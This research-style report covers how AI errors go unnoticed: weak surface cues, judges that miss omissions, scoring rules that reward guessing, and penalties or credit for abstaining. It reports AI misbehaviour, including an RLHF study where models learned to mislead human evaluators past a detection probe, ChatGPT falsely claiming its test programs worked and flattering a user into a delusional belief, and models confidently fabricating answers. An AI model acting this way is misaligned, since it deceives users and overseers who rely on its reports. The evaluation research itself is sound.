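People often judge an answer by how it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested whether such cues can separate right answers from wrong ones. They audited the small language model that Apple lets developers build into apps. The model runs on the user's device, and no one checks its output.

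The model reported an average confidence of about 99% on factual questions and was no more confident when it was right. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, it confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. Pandey and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using only 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. They used 3,019 short, high-confidence answers from the model, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, was 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

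No users took part, so the audit can't show what people would have noticed, only that these features offered almost no evidence of the mistake. A user who already knew the answer would still have spotted it.

Pandey and colleagues also tried signals that an app developer could compute automatically. All but the last in this table need only one answer from the model:

| Signal | AUROC, trivia questions | AUROC, school maths problems |
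|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers worked best. When the app withheld answers on which the five samples disagreed too much, confident answers to false-premise questions fell from 75% to 3%. On factual questions, the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of the questions. The check also takes five times as much computation and can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

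These were short answers from a small model, and longer reasoning may contain more signs of error. Length did carry some information on the maths problems, perhaps because the model wrote more when a problem was hard.

### Omissions

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because there is no false step to find. Suppose a model claims that *p*² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime *p*, but its proof covers only the primes other than 2 and 3. Each line of the proof is correct. Anyone told to try *p* = 2 can confirm the gap in seconds, since 2² − 1 is 3, but a reader who doesn't think of the small primes may reread the proof many times without noticing it. There is usually no similarly quick way to confirm that a proof has no gaps.

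Omitted cases can be detected in a mathematical proof. For example, a proof about primes might treat 2, 3 and all larger primes separately. A careful reader can check that these cases cover every prime, and the proof assistant Lean will reject the proof if it skips one. Nobody can write a complete list of cases for a conceptual question. A critic can show that an essay on a voting system missed an objection, but nobody can show that the essay answered every possible objection.

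Language models are particularly poor at noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) removed parts of documents and asked models what was missing. The models did badly, and worse when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially, but an evaluator can do this only if they already know where the gaps are.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in medical notes. AI "scribes" draft a note from a recorded consultation, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each a complete note and a copy with one error. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

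They tried eight designs for the judge, varying its instructions, its answer format and the number of times they asked it. When it scored both notes in a pair, it gave the flawed one the lower score 79–94% of the time for additions and alterations, but only 50–63% of the time for omissions, where guessing would score 50%. In practice, a judge sees only one note. Telling it to check for missing information and give a yes-or-no verdict made it flag more notes, but did little to help it tell incomplete notes from complete ones. It flagged 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones.

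Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better, because it replaced an open question about what was missing with a series of yes-or-no questions. One version caught 25% of the omissions with a false alarm rate of 3%, and another caught 37% with a false alarm rate of 6%. Both still missed most omissions, and both failed when the note mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. The eight original judges ran without extended reasoning, to match the budgets of deployed systems. A judge from another model family, which did use reasoning, caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, so models can do better than the original results.

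This remedy needs a source from which to draw the list. A transcript contains the facts that belong in a note, but no comparable source contains all the considerations that bear on a moral argument. A judge could list likely objections itself and check the essay against them, but it would not notice that the essay had missed an objection if its own list had missed it too.

Answer keys can also omit acceptable answers, which causes correct work to be marked wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models were much better at judging whether a given answer belonged on a list than at writing the list. When the models wrote tests for computer programs, the tests accepted only 19–42% of correct programs, often because they imposed requirements that the task did not state. Chen and colleagues then planted errors in finished keys and had models review them.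 After subtracting false alarms, the reviewers caught 30% of the wrong entries and 9% of the omissions, and the 9% may be no better than chance. Where a simple rule defined the list, letting the model reason before writing closed the gap between judging and listing, so some of these omissions are easy to prevent.

A judge may notice an omission without reflecting it in the score. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares human and AI marking of university-level proofs. In one example, a human expert gave half marks to proofs that omitted a necessary assumption, that a graph was connected. The AI judges did not penalise this omission properly. In other cases, they pointed out a fatal error in their comments but still gave generous partial credit, so anyone who looked only at the score would have missed the error.

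### Why harder questions let more errors through

A pass means less when less of the work is sound, as the earlier table of 100 proofs showed, so the same check is less trustworthy on harder questions. Suppose a check passes 90% of sound outputs and 20% of unsound ones, so *f* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.8. A model produces 1,000 outputs on an easier question, where 30% of its work is sound, and 1,000 on a harder one, where 5% is:

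| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs | 300 | 50 |
| Sound outputs accepted | 270 | 45 |
| Unsound outputs accepted | 140 | 190 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are unsound | 34% | 81% |

If *s* is the share of outputs that are sound, the share of accepted outputs that are unsound is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) / [*s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)].

As *s* approaches zero, the share of passed outputs that are unsound approaches 100% for any check that ever passes unsound work. To bring that share back to 34% on the harder question, the check would have to catch about 97.5% of unsound outputs instead of 80%. It will probably catch fewer, since errors on hard questions tend to be harder to see.

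Retrying until an output passes makes this less visible. On the harder question, a single output has a 23.5% chance of acceptance, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.765¹⁰, or 93%. But the chance that at least one of the ten is sound is only 40%. In 53% of cases, all ten are unsound and at least one passes. A system that returns the first output to pass would answer 93% of such questions, and about four in five of its answers would be unsound.

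These figures assume that the ten outputs succeed or fail independently. If the model keeps making the same mistake, the outputs will tend to pass or fail together. The chance that at least one passes is then lower, but when one does, several others may pass too and agree with it, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

### Training against a fallible judge

Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes it produce more of whatever the judge accepts, whereas drawing ten outputs and keeping one that passes doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to score well with the reward model. If the raters sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward wrong answers that look right.

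The best-known experiment on this is now mostly of historical interest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models of the time on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Then 35 people evaluated the arguments, with three minutes per argument, and ten students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes per program.

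After RLHF, human evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, although accuracy barely improved. On reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On programming tasks, it rose from 30% to 48%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, but those programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

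Wen and colleagues called this "unintended sophistry" because they had not set out to train a misleading model. They also tested a probe, a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had identified bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. One practical reason to distinguish deception from silent failure is that a detector for one may miss the other.

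Later work casts doubt on how much ordinary RLHF had to do with the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The trained model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and in their own run it gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

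A replication of one of Wen and colleagues' three experiments used full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model showed no sign of gaining reward while becoming less accurate. The replication did not include the human evaluation or the other two experiments. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters can't read a long source for every answer either.

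The finding that evaluators given three minutes accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers still stands. The dispute is over whether normal training produces such a model. It needn't when the reward model can see the evidence, the rerun suggests, because being right was then an easier way to earn reward than being persuasive. A conceptual question has no passage to show the judge, who has only the argument to go on, much as the reward model did in the original experiment. The original setup may therefore be a fair model of training on conceptual questions, even if it was a poor model of training on reading comprehension.

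### People misled about their own breakthroughs

Some people have spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot and become wrongly convinced that it is a major discovery. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2025, describes how this happened to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks and ChatGPT developed a mathematical framework that could supposedly break the encryption protecting global payments. ChatGPT wrote real programs to test the idea, and when they made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. Terence Tao, who reviewed the material for the newspaper, said the formulas blurred the technical and everyday meanings of terms, and that long, polished, structured replies make such work look rigorous.

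Brooks was suspicious and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. If each request had independently had even a 20% chance of exposing the error, the chance of 50 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 70,000. But the requests were not independent, because he was asking the same chatbot in the same conversation, so repeating them did little to make an unreliable check more reliable.

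Brooks finally described the work to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance of it being true as close to zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both supported the story as ChatGPT had. Gemini helped Brooks mostly because it received the claims without the weeks of conversation behind them. The blog post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) therefore recommends showing the work to a model with no memory of it, without saying whose work it is, since models often validate ideas that users present as their own. The post also warns against taking a critical verdict back to the first chatbot, which may persuade the user to reject it.

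Chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users, known as sycophancy, probably plays a large part. Futurism reports that Steven Adler ran automated classifiers on Brooks's transcript, which flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it can't show how common such cases are or how often flattery leads to them.

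### Human work has unnoticed errors too

People also make mistakes that nobody notices. Fox and colleagues wanted to use notes written by clinicians as their answer key, but when they audited 98 of them against the transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The notes averaged about 11 discrepancies in one collection and 7 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind in the first. Their standard was strict, since a short note can reasonably leave things out. Mathematics journals also publish unnoticed errors, such as the missing assumptions in the *Annals* theorems.

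It would therefore be unfair to hold AI work to a standard of no silent failures. Still, the usual checks may work less well on it, because reviewers developed their habits on human work. Someone who can write a long, properly formatted proof in a specialised field normally understands its basic definitions, so a referee can skim the routine parts. Skimming is less safe with AI proofs. In *IMProofBench*, graders found fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10% of the models' solutions, including some that a professional in the area would be unlikely to have. Copies of one model also tend to share their mistakes, so adding more of them as authors and reviewers gives less protection than adding more people would. This may matter most in automated research.

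People and models also miss different things. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, but they caught omissions roughly as often as false statements. AI judges are weakest at catching omissions. The two groups' tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but if the pattern holds, human reviewers would add the most by looking for what is missing.

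## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Language models that got stuck on research-level proofs used to present convincing but incorrect proofs instead of admitting failure. The usual scoring method encourages this because it gives a wrong answer the same mark as "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays under accuracy scoring

Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention (declining to give an answer or draw a conclusion). Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. If it names a date at random, it will be right about once in 365 attempts and score about 1/365 of a point on average. In general, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right.

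Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* in *Nature*, prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, as long as the grader awards only 0 or 1 and gives abstentions 0. They argue that developers use accuracy to choose models, data and training methods, which leads to models that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that confidently gave three different wrong answers when researchers asked for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation.

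Kalai and colleagues trace the guesses to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Even if the text contained no errors, the model could not work out a birthday that the text never mentions, because birthdays follow no pattern. They show that a model's rate of false statements after pretraining is at least roughly twice its error rate when it is used to sort valid statements from false ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors, but selecting models for accuracy works against that reduction.

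Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten influential benchmarks as they stood in mid-2025 and found that nearly all used accuracy scoring. Eight came from two collections, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Only WildBench, where AI judges rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for "I don't know", and it gave very little. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors.

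### The confidence threshold

Subtracting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the error penalty. A model that is right with probability *p* then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

by answering. This is above zero when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*, the probability of being right above which answering scores better than abstaining. An evaluator who wants a particular threshold can set *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*). The last three columns show the average score for answering at different levels of *p*:

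| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so answering is better than abstaining when *p* is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from all three scores and dividing by 1 − *t* converts them to 1, 0 and −*L*, where *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The same conversion applies to every model's score, so the ranking also stays the same.

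For example, suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while model B answers 50, gets 45 right and abstains on the rest. A leads on accuracy, 60 to 45. With a penalty of *L* = 1 per wrong answer, B leads 40 to 20. With *L* = 3, B scores 30 and A scores −60, and with *L* = 9, B scores 0 and A scores −300. If the evaluator instead gives 0.75 points for each abstention and no penalty for wrong answers, A scores 60 and B scores 82.5, which rescale to the same −60 and 30 as with *L* = 3.

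Exam boards have long used such penalties, and Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. The method also works for reasoning problems if someone can check the final answer. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used problems with whole-number answers and penalties of at most 1, so its thresholds never exceeded 0.5.

The benefit of being able to abstain is limited. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies an idealised learner that must learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. Compared with always answering, abstaining can reduce the learner's worst-case shortfall from a perfect score by a factor of at most 2 when *t* is 0.75 and at most 5 when *t* is 0.9, so any larger improvement has to come from knowing more.

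### Stating the penalty in the question

Evaluators have traditionally subtracted points for wrong answers when marking, without showing the model the scoring rule. The model then can't tell how cautious to be, and the right amount of caution depends on the question, because making up the weight limit of a lift does more harm than making up the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", in which the evaluator puts the scoring rule next to the question. With a confidence threshold of *t* = 0.75, the evaluator tells the model that abstaining counts as 75% correct and that it should abstain if it has less than a 75% chance of being right. With *t* = 0, the evaluator tells the model never to abstain.

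An open rubric, which tells the model how its answers will be scored, can show whether low accuracy comes from caution or from lack of knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from its caution.

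In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked whether different scoring rules would lead a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. They tried this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. Each cell shows the score without the method, then with it:

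| Model | Rule not stated, *L* = 0 | Rule not stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

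Under ordinary accuracy scoring (first column), the method lowers every model's score, so a developer who goes by accuracy would reject it. It raises every score in the other three columns. The third column is less informative because it uses a different version of the method. Errors there carry no penalty, so abstaining makes no sense, and the model picks the better of its two answers instead. That would probably raise accuracy without an open rubric too, but a system can choose the right version only if it is given the scoring rule.

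Scores at higher penalties can be calculated from the first two columns, whose difference is the share of wrong answers. Without the method, GPT-5 got about 44% wrong, so it would score about −0.83 at *L* = 3 and −3.47 at *L* = 9. With the method, it got 14% wrong and would score about zero at *L* = 3. At *L* = 9, all four models would score below zero even with the method.

Those calculations use answers that the models gave without knowing the rule. Kalai and colleagues also ran the test with the higher penalties stated, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. But without the agreement check, all four scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues see this as a sign of strong overconfidence.

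### Leaderboards that subtract for errors

Some leaderboards now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It subtracts one point for each wrong answer (*L* = 1), and net scores range from −100 to 100. At launch in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67, even though the company has since removed questions that became too easy.

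Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. The same answers would score 43 at *L* = 3 and −29 at *L* = 9. The model might well abstain more if told about the higher penalty, but a score of 67 doesn't show that it is ready for work where an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The lowest is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but its hallucination rate would be about 57% (12 out of 21), so it usually answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. A low rate therefore means that a model usually abstains when it doesn't have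 the right answer, not that it knows a lot.

Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties in the main benchmarks, not just in separate hallucination tests, because developers pay most attention to the main ones. There has been some movement in that direction. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its overall index and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the accuracy-only tests in the survey. The third batch of First Proof used a scale from −1 to 1, which creates the same incentive in research mathematics.

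A strict scoring rule can still fail to reward abstention. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This discourages a model from adding a doubtful claim to an otherwise good document. But submitting no document also scores zero, so *L* is 0 for the task as a whole, and a model can only gain by submitting something.

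### When the check misses errors

The threshold formula assumes that an answer key catches every wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues mention that AI judges sometimes mark wrong answers as correct and that this can encourage guessing, but they don't calculate the effect. The calculation below is this report's own extension of their formula.

Suppose a check catches a share *d* of wrong answers, and the ones it misses earn the full point. For now, suppose it never rejects a right answer. A wrong answer then earns 1 with probability 1 − *d* and loses *L* with probability *d*, which averages 1 − *d*(1 + *L*). Answering earns, on average,

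*p* + (1 − *p*)[1 − *d*(1 + *L*)] = 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*(1 + *L*),

which is above zero when

*p* > 1 − 1 / [*d*(1 + *L*)].

If *d* is 1, this is the original threshold, *L* / (1 + *L*). As *d* falls, so does the threshold:

| Detection rate *d* | Threshold at *L* = 1 | Threshold at *L* = 3 | Threshold at *L* = 9 | *L* needed for a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 3 |
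| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

With *L* = 3 and *d* = 0.25, a wrong answer earns 1 point three times in four and loses 3 points once in four. That averages zero, the same as abstaining, so the threshold is 0 and any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. The evaluator would have to raise the penalty to 15 to restore the threshold of 0.75.

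Detection rates this low do occur. One of the checklists for medical notes caught 25% of omissions, and checking against an answer key caught a third of the unsound solutions to olympiad-style problems. With a third caught, a penalty meant to make abstaining the better choice below 75% confidence in the reasoning would do so only below about 25%.

Raising the penalty causes trouble if the check also rejects right answers. If it does so at a false alarm rate *f*, a right answer earns 1 − *f*(1 + *L*) on average, and as long as *d* is greater than *f*, answering pays when

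*p* > [*d* − 1 / (1 + *L*)] / (*d* − *f*).

With *L* = 15, *d* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.05, a right answer earns 0.2 points on average and a wrong one −3. The confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. If the false alarm rate reached 6.25%, a model would do best to abstain even when certain.

False alarms are common enough to matter. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had people review a sample of the automatic marks because the lists of accepted answers could leave out valid ones.

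An evaluator who has estimated both rates from a hand-labelled sample can correct for them by setting

*L* = 1 / [*tf* + (1 − *t*)*d*] − 1.

For a threshold of 0.75 with *d* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.05, the right penalty is 9. But the scores become very noisy because the rule makes up for rare detection with large deductions. If a model gives ten wrong answers, there is a 6% chance that the check catches none of them and the model earns full marks.

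A single penalty also discourages some kinds of error more than others. Suppose a judge catches 90% of arithmetic mistakes but only 25% of omissions. At *L* = 3, if the likely error is an arithmetic mistake, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above 0.72. If the likely error is an omission, answering has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero. Training a model on these scores would make it more careful about arithmetic but wouldn't discourage it from guessing when it might omit something. Separate penalties would fix this, but only if the evaluator can tell in advance which kind of error is likely.

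An evaluator can't measure *d* or *f* on conceptual questions, and so can't calculate the penalty for a wrong answer. Instead of penalising wrong answers, a judge can deduct points for conclusions that go further than the reasons given for them.

### Too much abstention

A model can avoid every penalty by never answering. Whether it abstains too often depends on how often it would have been right. When GPT-5-mini was told never to abstain, it answered an additional 62% or so of the SimpleQA questions, and the share of all questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points. It was right on only about 9% of the additional questions, so abstaining on them made sense if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 0.1 times the credit for a right one.

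Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found much clearer over-abstention in small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. He added a line to the question telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. At a threshold of 0.5, the models with this line answered only 7% of questions. Moon then tried deciding for the models when to answer. He had each model rate its own answer, adjusted the ratings to match how often such answers were right, and showed the answer only if its adjusted rating exceeded 0.5. This gave answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right, so the models had been withholding many answers worth giving.

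Abstention can also be the correct response, not just the safe one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates questions that a model would probably get wrong from questions that have no answer, and sets a separate error limit for each kind. If someone asks for the date of a treaty that never existed, the best reply is that there was no such treaty. A scoring rule that gives every abstention 0 undervalues this reply.

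A high confidence threshold is a bad idea for work that someone will check easily and reliably. The AI agent that solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems was useful because Lean discarded the failures. If its developers had told it to attempt only the problems it was 75% sure of solving, it would probably have attempted none.

### Matching the penalty to the cost of an error

Benchmarks use round numbers for the penalty *L*, but in practice it can be calculated as the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one, both compared with abstaining. In the earlier example, a proof would cost $3,000 from an expert and $400 to check. A right proof from a model saves $2,600 and a wrong one wastes $400, so *L* is about 0.15 and the confidence threshold is 0.13. Suppose instead that nobody checks the proof and a team wastes $60,000 of work if it is wrong. A right proof then saves the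 full $3,000, so *L* is 20 and the threshold is 0.95. The confidence needed to offer the same proof therefore depends on whether someone will check it and how much would be lost if it were wrong.

No single penalty suits all the uses of a general-purpose model. Evaluators can publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so that readers can apply their own *L*. In the earlier example, model A beats model B if *L* is below 0.43 and loses if *L* is higher. But the shares are measured under one set of instructions and may differ under another.

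Another option is to ask the model for a probability and let each user apply a threshold to it. A scoring rule for this follows from the abstention reward. Suppose a model gives an answer with a stated probability *c* of being right, and an evaluator scores it as if it answered at every threshold below *c* and abstained at every threshold above. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

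1 − (1 − *c*)² / 2 if the answer is right, and (1 − *c*²) / 2 if it is wrong.

At *c* = 0.9, a right answer scores 0.995 and a wrong one scores 0.095. At *c* = 0.5, the scores are 0.875 and 0.375. The model's average score is highest when *c*, its reported confidence, equals the true probability that its answer is right.

A model that states its confidence accurately can still give people wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have no calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Users who ignore the stated confidence would be better off without those answers.

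The scheme works less well for longer pieces of reasoning. If a report contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. With *L* = 3 for the whole report, the model should withhold it, even though every claim easily clears the threshold. Scoring each claim separately avoids this, but it treats a mistake in a footnote like an error in the main conclusion unless the evaluator also weights the claims. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are deliberately simple and don't cover hedged answers such as "I would guess".

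### Whether models follow the rule, and where

An open rubric improves a model's behaviour only if the model adjusts to it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which varied from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so high that answering made sense only with 99% confidence. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

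Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but all remained below zero because they too often stated high confidence in wrong answers. In scores adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, but Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only −0.46.

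These results seem to conflict with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose models did abstain more as the threshold rose. The models and questions differed, and most of the models Wang and colleagues tested were small or cheap versions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that confidence predicted abstention in all four models it tested. But a model can use its confidence and still apply the wrong threshold. Moon notes that in the same work, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

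Moon's experiments show why a rise in abstention is weak evidence that a model is following the rule. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. Two paraphrases of the same rule at 0.75 produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. The models responded to the wording but hardly at all to the threshold. Larger models responded somewhat better in one of the tests, so this may not hold for the strongest current models. Evaluators can find out only by varying the threshold while keeping the wording fixed.

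Even a model that follows the rule perfectly in a test may not be cautious in ordinary use, where people rarely state a penalty. On SimpleQA with *L* = 1 and no agreement check, Grok 4 scored 0.22 when the question stated the rule and 0.02 when it didn't, and GPT-5 scored 0.18 and 0.05. This suggests that most of the caution that raised their scores depended on the stated rule. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, so a developer who wants to know how a model behaves with users needs those scores as well.

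Training can make a model cautious, but a small change to the prompt can undo that caution. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When he added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 93%. A user could easily make such a request without meaning to make the model less careful.

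A developer can instead use a separate component to estimate whether each of the model's answers is right and withhold the doubtful ones. Terven and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-14B, an open model. Compared with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, it raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5% on trivia questions like those used in training. On a different set of factual questions, it improved on the filter but scored below always abstaining. Moon's external threshold also scored below always abstaining at *t* = 0.75 when he calibrated it on one set of trivia and applied it to another. Both methods need questions with known answers that closely resemble the ones people will ask, and conceptual questions don't come with known answers.

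## Conclusions that outrun their support

A judge who can't tell whether a conclusion is true can still ask whether the reasons given justify it. A conclusion is unsupported if its author states it more strongly than those reasons warrant, whether or not it is true. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which describes a system for scoring exaggeration in scientific papers, uses a similar definition and looks at how far the evidence supports a claim, not just whether the evidence refutes it.

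### Unsupported is not the same as false

A question from the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is *n* = 1 only. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) reproduces a response in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave this answer. The model tried one set of values for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The conclusion is correct, but one failed set of values doesn't support it. The same reasoning would have ruled out *n* = 1 if the model had started with *a* = *b* = 1, for which no whole number *c* works.

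A conclusion can also be false and well supported. In 2025, a computer scientist could reasonably write that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was probably true, because decades of work had produced no algorithm fast enough to refute it. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, but the writer had judged the evidence available at the time correctly.

The other two cases differ only in wording. In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT presented an unproved lemma as a known result. It could have written "assuming this lemma" and offered a conditional result, as mathematicians often do.

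| Case | Is the conclusion true? | Do the reasons warrant it as stated? | Should it lose points for support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam answer based on one failed example | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The hypothesis is probably true", written in 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| "The result holds if this lemma does" | Unknown | Yes | No |
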